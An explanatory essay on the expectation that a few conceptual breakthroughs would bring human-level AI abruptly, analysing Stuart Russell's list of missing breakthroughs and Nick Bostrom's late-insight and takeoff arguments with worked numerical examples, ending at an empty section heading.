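# The expectation that a few conceptual breakthroughs would bring human-level AI abruptly

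## The expectation and the claims it combines

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a computer system that can do about as well as people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea about how to build AI that more data, computing power or engineering would not have supplied. Two widely read books of the 2010s tied the arrival of human-level AI to breakthroughs still to come. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) thought it possible that one late insight would take AI from below human level to far above it in one step. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) held that AI still lacked several conceptual breakthroughs. He warned that they could come at any time, but found it somewhat reassuring that there was more than one.

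Both books predate the systems that now dominate the field. *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, nearly three years before researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019, after OpenAI had announced the language model GPT-2 (February 2019) and before the much larger GPT-3 (May 2020). Russell wrote part of its chapter on the missing breakthroughs in July 2018, since he mentions there that he is about to watch France play Croatia in the World Cup final. He added an afterword on later developments for a 2023 reissue.

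### Language models and how developers train them

A *neural network* is a program made of many small calculating units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes a simple function of the sum to the next layer. Large networks have billions of weights, which start as random numbers and are then adjusted by *training*, not chosen by programmers. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer (the *loss*), and calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss. It then moves every weight a little in that direction and goes on to the next example. In symbols, each step replaces a weight *w* with *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

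A *language model* is a neural network that predicts text. Developers split a huge collection of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss at that point is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that followed. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after "The capital of France is", the loss is 0.69; at 0.9 it is 0.11. Knowing grammar and facts helps lower the average loss, as does some grasp of how an argument or a computer program continues. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

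*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and about 300 billion tokens, that is roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. In discussions of AI progress, "scale" usually means more weights, more text and more compute.

A model trained only to predict text will continue text rather than follow instructions, so developers train it further, partly by *reinforcement learning*. The system tries something and receives a score (the *reward*), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Russell gives the example of a robot that learns to stand up because its reward rises with the height of its head above the ground, but he points out that the human trainer must already know what standing up is to define the reward. For a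 language model, the reward may come from people who rate its answers, or from an automatic check that a mathematical answer is right or that a program runs. Training with such checks has produced *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

The transformer was a new idea, whereas OpenAI got from GPT-2 to GPT-3 mainly by training a larger model on more text with more compute. The dispute about breakthroughs is over how far this kind of scaling can go without more new ideas.

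### Four claims

The expectation that a few ideas would bring human-level AI abruptly contains four claims:

1. *Necessity*: human-level AI needs new ideas, and not only more data and computing power.
2. *Fewness*: only a few such ideas are missing.
3. *Unpredictability*: the missing ideas could come at any time.
4. *Abruptness*: the last of them would cause a jump.

A *jump*, or discontinuity, is progress in one step that would have taken many years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures jumps in years of progress at that rate. If the best chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year, and a new program was rated 600 points above the previous best, that would be a jump of twelve years.

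Russell defended Necessity bluntly, writing that faster machines "just give you the wrong answer more quickly". He imagined the field's leading experts working as one team, with unlimited resources, to combine the best ideas then available into a human-level system. He predicted that they would fail because the system would not understand what was going on around it or what people wanted from it. Later events can test this strong claim, but it has no bearing on how quickly human-level AI would follow a breakthrough. Suppose that AI systems lose each day's learning overnight and that no amount of data fixes this. In 2031 a laboratory finds the idea that does, but the first version keeps only a tenth of what it should and costs twenty times as much to run. Engineers then need nine years to bring it up to the human standard, so the idea is necessary but does not bring human-level AI abruptly.

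Russell also claimed that few breakthroughs remained. He described four missing capacities, ranging from understanding language to managing one's own thinking, and added that once researchers had solved these "there may be more, but not very many more". There is no natural way to count breakthroughs, however. One historian could count the whole of modern neural networks as a single idea, and another could count several hundred, from the method for computing weight changes to tricks that keep training stable. Even if everyone agreed that only one idea was missing, progress after its discovery could still be gradual. For example, AI might already do a day's professional work well and lack only the idea that would let it run a project for months. Once someone found that idea, developers might train AI on tasks that last a week, then a month, then a year. If each extension took eighteen months,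 reaching year-long tasks would take four and a half years.

Bostrom and Russell agree most clearly that the breakthroughs are unpredictable. Bostrom warned in his preface that his book's argument did not assume that a big breakthrough was near, or that anyone could say precisely when one would come. Russell usually refused to give a date and recalled predictions that had failed, such as the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's in 1960 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. He preferred the 1977 estimate by John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, of between five and 500 years. In the getAbstract Journal interview *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, Russell said that the breakthroughs could happen overnight, as the physicist Leo Szilard's idea for a nuclear chain reaction had.

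These claims don't imply that human-level AI was close. When a questioner pressed him, Russell guessed that superintelligent AI would arrive within his children's lifetime, or about eighty years, and he considered this more conservative than the typical AI researcher's view. Unpredictability doesn't imply a jump either. If forty small ideas remained to be found, and each added about as much as an ordinary year's work, progress would look gradual over the long run even though nobody could predict when any one of them would arrive.

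Bostrom and Russell both hedged on abruptness. Bostrom's leap depends on programmers missing one key insight for a long time while getting everything else right. Russell wrote that if just one breakthrough were missing, superintelligent AI "could arrive quite suddenly", but that the need for several left "some breathing space".

Suppose each missing idea has a 10 percent chance of turning up in any given year, independently of the others. If one idea is missing, the field has a 10 percent chance of having everything it needs within a year and about a 65 percent chance within ten years. If four are missing, those chances fall to 0.01 percent and about 18 percent. Russell is therefore right to take comfort about timing, but needing more ideas doesn't make the final step any smaller. Once three of the four have arrived, the last has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, with everything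 else already in place.

One of Russell's arguments suggests a smaller final step, though he offered it as a reason for not giving dates. He argued that there is no clear threshold to cross, because machines already beat people in some areas, those areas will widen, and systems with superhuman skill in fields such as biomedical research or corporate planning will probably exist well before a completely general one. If so, the last breakthrough would add less, because many machines would already be very capable. This is hard to reconcile with a sudden arrival, and Russell did not try to do so.

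### A jump to human level and a fast takeoff after it

In this debate, "abrupt" can describe either how AI reaches human level or how it then advances to *superintelligence*, a system that greatly exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks. This second stage is usually called the *takeoff*.

Bostrom separated the time AI needs to reach human level from the speed of its takeoff afterwards, using a graph of machine capability against time. A horizontal line marks the human baseline, which he defined as the abilities of a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids of a developed country, fixed at their 2014 level. The takeoff starts when a machine reaches this line and ends at "strong superintelligence", far above the combined abilities of all humanity. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast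 if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He noted that one could expect a very long wait before AI reaches the baseline, then a very rapid ascent. He thought a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive, but Brundage pointed out in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the book, that Bostrom did not rule out a slow one.

Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, gave the two hypotheses separate names, "sudden emergence" and "explosive aftermath", because people so often discussed them as one. The wiki article *Sudden emergence* describes sudden emergence as a discontinuity *to* AGI (artificial general intelligence, a common name for human-level AI) rather than *from* it. It adds that it is often unclear which of the two people mean by "hard takeoff".

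A sudden jump to human-level AI and a fast takeoff from there to superintelligence can each happen without the other. AI might improve steadily and reach human level after thirty years, after which thousands of copies of the system take over AI research and build a superintelligence in five months. That takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition but quick by ordinary standards, and it involves no earlier jump or conceptual breakthrough. Or a new idea might lift AI to human level in a week, and progress might then stall for decades because every further gain needs slow experiments or much larger machines.

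The books make the two easy to confuse. Bostrom's late insight takes the machine from below human level to radically above it in one step. Russell wrote of the breakthroughs needed for superintelligence, and half a page later of those needed for human-level AI, as if they were the same ones, and perhaps he thought they were. Scott Alexander's review of Russell's book, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), remarked that Russell, unlike Bostrom, did not assume a super-fast takeoff and needed only the weaker premise that AI would at some point become smarter than people. Abruptness, as defined above, concerns the arrival at human level, so evidence that AI will speed up its own development afterwards is not evidence for it.

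Progress can also be fast without a jump. A quantity that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year without leaving its trend. The LessWrong essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes how the debate moved from whether progress would be fast or slow to whether it would be continuous. It quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected very powerful AI to precede incredibly powerful AI, probably by some years. The essay adds that progress could still be continuous if that gap were short. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, illustrates the point with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Each was much better than the one before, but none was a complete surprise given the growth in scale and the better training methods.

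### Surprise and real jumps

People can also experience gradual technical progress as an abrupt change. Suppose a translation program's error rate falls a little every year for fifteen years. Publishers ignore the program while it makes more mistakes than a human translator, then all switch to it in the year it makes fewer. The change is sudden for translators, even though the program improved only a little that year.

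Bostrom took one explanation of such surprises from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A dull person and Einstein are close together on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, though people treat them as opposite extremes. A machine that improves steadily along this wider scale seems merely stupid for years, then passes through the whole human range in perhaps a month. Bostrom gave this, along with his case of the late insight, as a reason why making AI more intelligent might be easier than it looks. His third case was an AI with a specialised part and a general part, whose results come from whichever part is better at the time. The general part can improve for years without any visible effect, until it becomes better than the specialised part and the results start to improve.

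A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group on the book, objected that in two of the three cases the improvement was there all along and observers failed to see it. Only the late insight makes progress itself suddenly easier. The participant thought such an insight was conceivable but seemed rare at a large scale, and saw nothing in the argument specific to intelligence, since anyone could say the same of any unfinished project.

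## Russell's list of missing breakthroughs

Russell described the missing breakthroughs in chapter 3 of *Human Compatible*, on pages 78 to 93 of the 2019 Viking edition. He first wrote that more engineers, more data and bigger computers would not produce human-level AI, and that even his imagined team of leading experts with unlimited resources would fail. He dismissed as meaningless the charts futurists draw of when computers will exceed the raw power of insect, mouse and human brains. On page 37 he identified software as the obstacle, because nobody yet knew how to make a machine really intelligent, even one the size of the universe.

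Russell's main reason for doubting that larger neural networks would be enough, given in an appendix, is that they are circuits, and circuits express general knowledge wastefully. The rules of Go fill about a page in a logical language that has phrases such as "for every point on the board", but millions of pages in a simpler logic where one must write out every case separately. Russell thought that networks had the same weakness. To hold even simple general knowledge, they would need vast numbers of weights and more training examples than the universe could ever supply.

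But the brain is a circuit too, so the argument seems to rule out intelligence in brains as well. Russell replied that the brain also consists of atoms, and collecting lots of atoms doesn't produce intelligence. The parts have to be arranged in the right way, and he saw no sign that deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) could produce that arrangement on its own. This leaves open whether training might still find a suitable arrangement. On page 291, Russell remarked that image-recognition networks seem to discover eyes, stripes and simple shapes, which nobody builds in.

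Russell also wrote, on page 36, that large quantum computers might overcome some of the barriers that would otherwise require conceptual advances. Quantum computers exploit the behaviour of very small physical systems to solve some problems in far fewer steps than ordinary machines. In *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, an Aventine podcast interview after the book, he said hardware had also contributed to past progress. Once neural networks looked promising for images, around 2010 to 2012, developers had a reason to build faster machines for them. He thought existing computers had enough power for superintelligence, but people didn't know how to program them properly.

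To work out which ideas were missing, Russell asked how the experts' combined system would break down. He came up with four problems.

### Language and common sense (pp. 79–82)

People learn most of what they know from other people, through language. Russell counted the words themselves as part of that knowledge. For example, "copper" names a collection of atoms that obeys many general laws, such as those about density, conductivity and melting point. There is almost nothing to say about an equally large collection of random atoms, which he called "arglebarglium". A machine that really understood language would get the useful concepts ready-made, and could skip tens of thousands of years of learning by more than 100 billion people.

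In 2019 machines could not read well enough to do this. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could extract simple information from clear statements but couldn't follow a long chain of reasoning through several sources. Russell's example of a task well beyond the systems of the time was to read every available document up to the end of 1973 and then assess, with explanations, how the impeachment process against President Nixon would probably turn out.

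He also took a question from a test for American fourth graders, who are nine or ten years old. In the question, pupils are planning a roller-skate race and must choose the best surface from gravel, sand, blacktop and grass. A machine has to analyse the grammar and pick the right meanings of the words. It also has to know that people will race with skates on their feet, that they will skate on the surface rather than watch from it, and what makes a surface good for racing. Russell suggested considering how the answer might change if sadistic army trainers were planning the race instead of fourth graders.

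The underlying difficulty is that reading requires knowledge, which comes largely from reading. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to get around this with NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning), a program meant to learn a little from easy texts and use that to read harder ones. Between 2010 and 2018, it acquired over 120 million "beliefs" from English text on the web. Some were correct, for example that the Maple Leafs play hockey, but NELL assigned confidence to only 3 percent of the total. Its mistakes caused it to misread more text and make further mistakes, and human experts regularly had to remove nonsense such as the belief that Nepal is also known as the United States.

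Russell suspected that there might be "no single breakthrough" that would turn this downward spiral into an upward one. The basic process seemed right to him, and he thought it might eventually work if researchers gave the program a good stock of hand-coded knowledge, found richer ways to represent events, causes and other people's beliefs, and improved its handling of uncertain meanings. Although this item appears in his list of breakthroughs, it describes steady work.

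Steady work could still have a sudden effect here, because what a program learns from reading affects how well it reads next. Suppose a program decides whether a statement is true by a majority vote of three sentences, and reads each sentence correctly with probability *p*, the share of its existing beliefs that are correct. The correct share of its new beliefs is then 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A program that starts at 40 percent falls to 35, 28 and then 20, while one that starts at 60 percent climbs to 65, 72, 80 and then 90. Engineers who slowly improved such a program would see it fail for years, then improve on its own once they got it past 50 percent. Real reading is much messier, but the example shows how a jump could happen without any single new idea.

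### Cumulative learning of concepts and theories (pp. 82–87)

On September 14, 2015, detectors in Washington State and Louisiana registered gravitational waves, or ripples in space, from two black holes that had merged about 1.4 billion years earlier. The waves changed distances so slightly that the same proportional change in the distance to Proxima Centauri, 4.4 light years away, would be the width of a human hair. Scientists at LIGO, the observatory that runs the detectors, knew what to look for because they had calculated the wave's exact shape from Einstein's general theory of relativity.

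Russell used this discovery to argue against the idea that enough data and a big enough network will do everything. One could in principle describe science as a single step from everything humans have ever seen, heard and felt to a hypothesis about LIGO's readings, but Russell wrote that "it cannot be done". Scientists instead built on earlier knowledge. Each generation inherited the books and papers of the one before, without the experiences behind them, and used those writings to make sense of new observations. The process included mistakes, such as chemists' belief that burning things release a substance called phlogiston.

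A machine that learned in this way would have to decide which data are relevant. The day of the week and the baseball schedule matter to a model of traffic on the San Francisco Bay Bridge, but LIGO's model leaves them out and includes the masses of the black holes and how fast they circle each other. In 2019 engineers usually made these choices, using what they already knew about the subject. Russell called this kind of background knowledge an *overhypothesis*, a term the philosopher Nelson Goodman used in 1954 for a belief about which sorts of hypothesis are worth considering. Russell thought researchers had only rudimentary ideas about how to get a machine to use such knowledge.

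The machine would also have to invent concepts. Newton could work with mass and acceleration because Galileo and others had already developed them, and Rutherford needed the concept of an electron to describe the atom. Russell gives the example of a robot that learns backgammon by watching. It notices that players sometimes move three or four pieces instead of one or two, always after a roll such as 2-2 or 5-5. If it can define a new concept, "doubles", it can state the rule much more briefly. Programs could already do this in simple cases, but in harder ones the number of possible concepts becomes enormous. This made Russell more curious about how image networks find useful features with such simple training. He wrote that if researchers understood that, they might apply the same method to scientific concepts, which would be a significant step towards general-purpose AI.

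Russell gave two standards for solving this problem, so it is hard to say what would count. He said that machines were a very long way from matching the cumulative learning of the scientific community, or of ordinary people in their own lifetimes. No one person could meet the first standard, since what LIGO did took thousands of people working over centuries. A machine that could learn a new trade or a new branch of physics as well as a good student would meet the second, and that seems to be enough for human-level AI.

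### Discovering actions (pp. 87–90)

Russell believed that the most important step still needed was for machines to plan at many levels of detail at once, as people do. He estimated that a PhD takes about a trillion actions, counting each signal to a muscle, and nobody could plan them one by one. A student instead plans to pass the exams, find a topic and write a thesis, and fills in the details later. If every action breaks down into a dozen smaller ones, eleven levels cover about 740 billion muscle signals, and the student never has to think about more than a dozen steps at a time.

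In the getAbstract Journal interview, Russell compared this with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He said AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, which is amazing for Go, but driving to work involves tens of millions of decisions about movement.

People inherit most of their high-level actions from their culture. Buying a plane ticket, for example, is now a single step in a plan, but in 1910 getting a seat on a plane would have taken a long and unpredictable series of letters and negotiations with the pioneers of flight. If people gave a machine a ready-made hierarchy of actions, existing algorithms could use it to make complex plans. The algorithms could also carry out a plan whose later parts were still vague, as long as the next physical movement was always ready.

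Nobody had a method for a machine to build the hierarchy itself. A trainer who rewards a robot for raising its head has already supplied the idea of standing up. Russell wanted a robot that starts out knowing only that it can send electric currents to its motors. It would then discover that being upright is useful, because walking, shaking hands and looking over a wall all depend on it. He wanted it to discover opening doors, tying knots and cooking dinner in the same way, as well as actions that have no name in any language because no human has thought of them.

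Here Russell gave his plainest warning about timing, saying that the advance could come "any moment, just by putting some existing ideas together in the right way". He pointed to a 2018 paper in which DeepMind researchers described a system that played the video game *Quake III Arena* at human level. They wrote that it represented events on several timescales and that this promoted coherent sequences of actions. Russell wasn't completely sure what they meant. It sounded to him like progress, but he suspected that the complete answer was still missing. Once machines had it, he expected them to look further ahead than people and take more information into account, so that they would anticipate people's every move in any conflict.

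### Managing mental activity (pp. 90–92)

A thinking machine must also choose what to think about. For each move, AlphaGo performed millions or billions of small computations, each of which added a branch to its tree of possible continuations and evaluated the resulting position. It chose the branches that it calculated would most improve its final decision, which was manageable because all its computations were of the same kind. Russell guessed that Lee Sedol performed no more than a few thousand computations per move, but of many different kinds. A human player divides the board into smaller contests, sets goals such as keeping a group of stones alive, and rules out whole classes of moves because they fail to answer a threat.

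In principle, a computation is worth doing if it improves the decision by more than the time it takes is worth. A traveller with five minutes to catch a train should look up the platform and leave next month's fares for later. The rule is hard to apply in general because estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. Russell had long been interested in how to decide well with limited time and computing power, and in 1991 he and Eric Wefald published a book on limited rationality, *Do the Right Thing*.

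In 2019 Russell wrote that nobody knew how to organise such varied mental work, combine the results, and divide up computing time to reach good decisions quickly. He was sure that a design as simple as AlphaGo's could not do it. Real-world decisions can reach billions of small steps ahead, with an almost infinite number of possible actions at any point. He thought that a system that solved this problem and could also discover new actions would be a formidable decision maker, free of people's tiny short-term memory and slow hardware. He offered no equivalent of the Watergate task or the roller-skate question for managing mental activity, so success would be harder to recognise.

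### How many ideas were missing, and what followed for a sudden arrival

After describing the four problems, Russell imagined a system that combined their solutions with everything else researchers knew how to do. He concluded on pages 92 and 93 that "it's not obvious that anything else of great significance is missing", at least for a system that is effective in achieving its objectives. He said the only way to be sure was to build it and see. He had sounded less certain on page 78, where he allowed for a few more problems.

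In the Aventine interview, Russell said that AI might need half a dozen more major breakthroughs, or perhaps ten, but he didn't think it would need 100 or 1,000. By a breakthrough he meant a core idea that opens the next big phase of a technology, and he thought AI had perhaps had a dozen or 20 so far. Over the sixty-odd years since the field's founding in 1956, that averages one every three to five years. At the same rate, another five to ten would take 15 to 55 years. Russell didn't make this calculation, and he would probably object to it, since he held that breakthroughs follow no schedule.

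The numbers are also less reliable than they seem, because the book lists problems, and the ideas that would solve them are unknown. A problem may take many ideas to solve, as Russell suspected of language, or one idea may solve several problems. Russell wrote that people pass on their library of actions partly through language, and that scientists inherit earlier knowledge in writing. A machine that could really read would therefore acquire many high-level actions and scientific concepts without having to discover them.

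Russell thought the need for several breakthroughs gave some breathing space, so his list was partly a reason not to expect human-level AI to arrive suddenly. There is less breathing space if one idea leads to several of the breakthroughs. In the earlier example, four independent ideas had about an 18 percent chance of all being found within ten years. If the breakthrough in language also delivers two of the others, only two separate discoveries are needed, and the chance rises to about 42 percent.

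Russell gave other reasons to expect a gradual arrival, though he didn't always present them as such. On page 63 he explained that a good idea in AI often goes unnoticed at first. It may bring little improvement until a complementary idea appears, and the public hears of a breakthrough only when the accumulated work becomes worth turning into a product or demonstration. Researchers worked out the mathematics of the networks that later transformed image recognition more than twenty years before those networks made headlines. The public saw Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, as a massive breakthrough, but the computer's basic design dated from 1950. The ratings of the best chess programs had risen in an almost straight line since 1965, and anyone who extended the line from 1994 would have predicted a win over Kasparov in 1997.

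The John McCarthy remark that Russell quoted on page 77 also suggests some delay. McCarthy gave his estimate of five to 500 years in a 1977 interview, where he said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. The Manhattan Project was the huge American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. McCarthy was joking about the figures, but he put insight well ahead of engineering and still expected a good deal of engineering to follow. Russell cited him only to show that the date was unpredictable. Russell's own comparison, on the same page, was with Szilard's idea of a chain reaction, which came hours after a leading expert had dismissed atomic energy. Even so, Russell thought it quite unlikely that AI would succeed within the next few years.

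### Russell's view after GPT-3

Russell (2022) returned to the missing breakthroughs in *If We Succeed*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, when GPT-3 was nearly two years old. He granted that GPT-3 showed intriguing abilities to respond meaningfully to questions, but still found it "overly optimistic" to think that more data or computing power would be enough. Language systems processed thousands of times more text in a few days than any human has ever read, he wrote, yet their understanding was "brittle and often parrot-like". He also named long-term decision-making and the cumulative use of knowledge in learning as areas that needed breakthroughs. He no longer listed managing mental activity, though he didn't claim that the new list was complete.

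In the Aventine interview, Russell used image recognition to show how people can read too much into a system's success. Image networks reached 98 percent accuracy on a standard test, better than people who had practised for weeks. Researchers at MIT then found that in many cases the networks were just as accurate when shown only a few pixels from the edge of the picture and none of the object. They had picked up on backgrounds that happened to go with certain objects in the training pictures. A high score on a language test could be misleading in the same way.

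Russell also thought it likely that in the coming decade researchers would turn away from end-to-end deep learning, in which a single network learns to go from raw input to final output. He expected them to return to systems with separate parts, each with a clear meaning in terms of logic or probability, and to use deep learning mainly to connect these parts to sights and sounds. He wrote that Waymo's self-driving cars already worked this way. Such systems would be easier to analyse, and people could improve them by supplying knowledge directly instead of more training data. He repeated his objection that circuits are bad at expressing general knowledge, and he thought that failures in prominent projects such as self-driving cars might push researchers in the same direction. He acknowledged that his view was far from universally shared. By December 2026, nearly halfway through the decade,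 researchers had not made this shift, and large neural networks were still at the core of the leading systems.

Russell went further on abruptness in his 2022 essay than in the book. He wrote that there would be no single moment at which AI exceeds human intelligence, because machine abilities are too uneven to fit on one scale. A search engine, for example, has an excellent memory but cannot plan at all, and the reverse is true of a chess program. But he added that by the time AI systems could do every kind of thinking, they would almost certainly be far beyond people in many areas, because of the speed, memory and input capacity of computers. This makes the lack of a threshold less reassuring, because if a system lacks only one ability it needs to be general, whoever supplies that ability will complete a machine that is already superhuman at much of the rest.

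## Bostrom's argument that one late insight could cause a jump

Eight years before Russell's 2022 essay, Bostrom had described much the same machine, an AI that is complete except for one idea. It is one of several cases in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom asked how quickly AI would get from human level to superintelligence. He built the chapter around a schematic equation (p. 65):

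rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the design effort put into improving a system, weighted by quality. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by a given amount. If a laboratory puts in 20 units of effort a year and recalcitrance is 10, the system gains 2 points of intelligence a year. If recalcitrance then falls to 0.1, the system gains 200 points a year.

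Bostrom called the equation "merely qualitative", because there are no agreed units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. If there were, a system's recalcitrance would be the effort divided by the improvement it produced (p. 66). The equation is therefore true by definition, and the argument depends on how effort and recalcitrance change as AI nears human level. Bostrom thought recalcitrance could fall as well as rise. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the corners and edges are easy to place and the middle is hard, but the last pieces are easy again because few gaps remain.

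Katja Grace, who ran the 2014 online reading group on the book, laid out the chapter's argument in *Superintelligence 6*. When AI reaches human level, recalcitrance will probably fall or stay the same, while effort will rise because success attracts money and researchers. Progress stays fast until the "crossover", when the system's own work starts to drive most of its improvement. From then on, effort grows with the system's ability, recalcitrance doesn't rise much, and superintelligence follows within minutes to years of human-level AI. Grace did not think the argument held. She thought its most controversial step was the assumption that fast progress before the crossover must either become explosive or bring the crossover close.

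Grace also looked for evidence that more effort speeds up progress. In renewable energy, government funding rose steeply in the early 1980s after an oil crisis, but she found surprisingly little connection between the funding and several measures of technical progress, some of which followed an almost straight line. This was one quick comparison, but if AI progress responded to funding in the same way, a rush of money into a promising system would achieve less than Bostrom expected.

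The argument starts from a machine that is already at human level. The late insight is only one reason why recalcitrance might be low, so Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff could hold without it. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was a real possibility even if recalcitrance stayed constant or rose slightly, because effort would grow (p. 74). The late insight is the only one of his cases in which AI skips levels. In his worked example of a self-improving AI, the system becomes a thousand times more powerful in under 18 months, but it passes through every level on the way (p. 76).

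### The missing insight

Bostrom first raised the possibility of a late breakthrough on page 68, while comparing AI with whole brain emulation (scanning a brain and running a copy of it on a computer). Researchers who emulated an insect's brain could roughly estimate how much work a human brain would take. AI may have no such early milestone. The search might seem "lost in dense jungle until an unexpected breakthrough reveals the finishing line" a few short steps ahead. This image is mainly about how hard it is to predict when human-level AI will arrive, and some steps would still remain after the breakthrough.

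On the next page, Bostrom described the leap in a single sentence about an AI that is late because "one key insight long eludes programmers". He gave no historical example and offered the case as a possibility. He wrote in his preface that he had placed every "might" and "possibly" in the book deliberately (p. viii). He concluded only that recalcitrance for algorithms is low in at least some possible circumstances (p. 70). He based his forecast that a takeoff would more likely be fast or moderate than slow (p. 77) on the whole chapter.

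Bostrom's argument seems to need three premises that he didn't spell out. The first is that everything else in the system is ready. The second is that the missing part has no useful partial version, so it is nearly worthless until the idea arrives. The third is that the parts' contributions multiply instead of adding, so one very weak part ruins the performance of the whole.

Suppose an AI has five parts, each scored so that 1 is the human level. Four of them score 1, and the fifth scores 0.01 because nobody has found the idea it needs. If the system's performance is the product of the five scores, it is 0.01, and finding the idea raises it to 1 in one step. If performance is the average, it is already 0.802, and finding the idea raises it by about a quarter. The table adds two variations, in which the other four parts are worse or better than human.

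| Score of each of the other four parts | Product, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 → 1 | 0.802 → 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.000625 → 0.0625 | 0.402 → 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.81 → 81 | 2.402 → 2.6 |

When the other parts score 0.5, the idea still makes the product a hundred times larger, but the system only reaches a sixteenth of human level and needs much more work. When they score 3, the idea takes the system from just below human level to far above it, as Bostrom described. His jump therefore requires the other parts to be much better than human before anyone has the idea. That isn't absurd, since computers already have superhuman speed and memory.

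There is no jump if the weak part can improve gradually. If its score doubles every year, from 0.01 to 0.02 to 0.04, it takes nearly seven years to reach 1, and the product also doubles every year.

Whether recalcitrance is low in Bostrom's case depends on when one starts measuring. If researchers spent thirty years looking for the idea, their effort produced no improvement in the system for thirty years and then a large one in a day. Averaged over the whole period, recalcitrance might be quite ordinary.

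### How plausible the premises are

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives a simple example of what happens when the other parts aren't ready. Every meal needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes 1 unit of work, but the first hot dog takes 1 unit, the second 2, the third 3 and so on. A cook with 54 units of work can make nine meals, spending 45 units on hot dogs and 9 on buns. If a new machine makes the buns without any work, the cook still can't make a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55 units. Yudkowsky was writing about the evolution of brains, but AI developers could face the same problem. Until they have the missing idea, they can't run the complete system, so they can't be sure which of its other parts will hold it back.

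The multiplying premise is much weaker if people can supply the missing ability themselves. In the last row of the table, a person who supplied it at human level would already get a result of 81 by working with the machine. The new idea would save that person's labour without improving the result. AI Impacts similarly argued that self-driving cars won't bring a jump in navigation, because human drivers already use computers to find their way. But people can't borrow every ability from a machine. A computer's quick reactions, for example, are of little use to a driver who still has to steer. A late insight would make the most difference where the machine's main strength is speed and a human helper would slow everything down.

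If intelligence is basically one simple algorithm, there might be no useful partial version of it, and people might discover it in one step. AI Impacts gave some reasons to think there is such an algorithm. Intelligence evolved fairly quickly, and the mental operations needed for Go might be nearly all that a large class of other intellectual tasks requires. The existence of such an algorithm would answer a reading-group participant's objection that nothing in Bostrom's argument was specific to intelligence.

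AI Impacts found the argument weak, because people have invented many simple things before and jumps have been rare. (A comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* disputes how rare, based on a sample of 50 technologies.) The argument can also support gradual progress. If deep learning is already the one algorithm, the main remaining task is to get enough hardware, and one would normally expect that to bring gradual progress. It is also not clear that general intelligence comes only in a complete form, because if an ideal AI would be much smarter than people, then people are a working but inferior version.

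Developers also have a financial reason to build partial versions. AI Impacts imagined that guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money would not jump even if speed did. An important gap in an AI would similarly attract spending on makeshift solutions. For example, a laboratory whose AI forgets each day's work could have it keep a diary and reread it every morning. If this raises the weak part from 0.01 to 0.2, the real solution will later bring a fivefold gain instead of a hundredfold one.

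### Steady progress that looks sudden

Bostrom's example of a system with a specialised part and a general part (pp. 69–70) does not depend on a late insight. Suppose the specialised part always scores 50, while the general part starts at 10 and improves by 10 points a year. The overall score is the larger of the two. It stays at 50 through year four, then rises without a jump, to 60 in year five and 70 in year six.

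Bostrom wrote that the system's recalcitrance has plummeted at this point. This is true of the system as a whole, because a year's effort used to add nothing to its score and now adds 10 points. But the general part was just as easy to improve all along. Developers who tested it separately would have seen scores of 10, 20 and 30, and could have predicted the year in which it would overtake the specialised part.

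*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* defines discontinuity more broadly, to include a sudden change in the rate of progress as well as in the level. The two-part system would count under that definition, because its rate of progress goes from zero to 10 points a year. Its level would leap only if the general part went from well below 50 to well above it in one step, which would require an explanation such as a late insight.

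The comparison between the village idiot and Einstein, which Bostrom took from Yudkowsky, also describes a steady advance that people misread. In the caption to his drawing of the scale (p. 70), Bostrom wrote with unusual confidence that it will "almost certainly" be harder to build a machine as smart as the village idiot than to improve it until it is much smarter than any human. The drawing can't establish this, because it places the two men side by side on a scale of minds, while the speed of progress depends on how much research it takes to get from one to the other. AI Impacts also thought it unlikely that people are so close together on the scale. Chess programs took roughly thirty years to get from club level to Kasparov's, though chess is only one skill.

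### Overhangs of text and hardware

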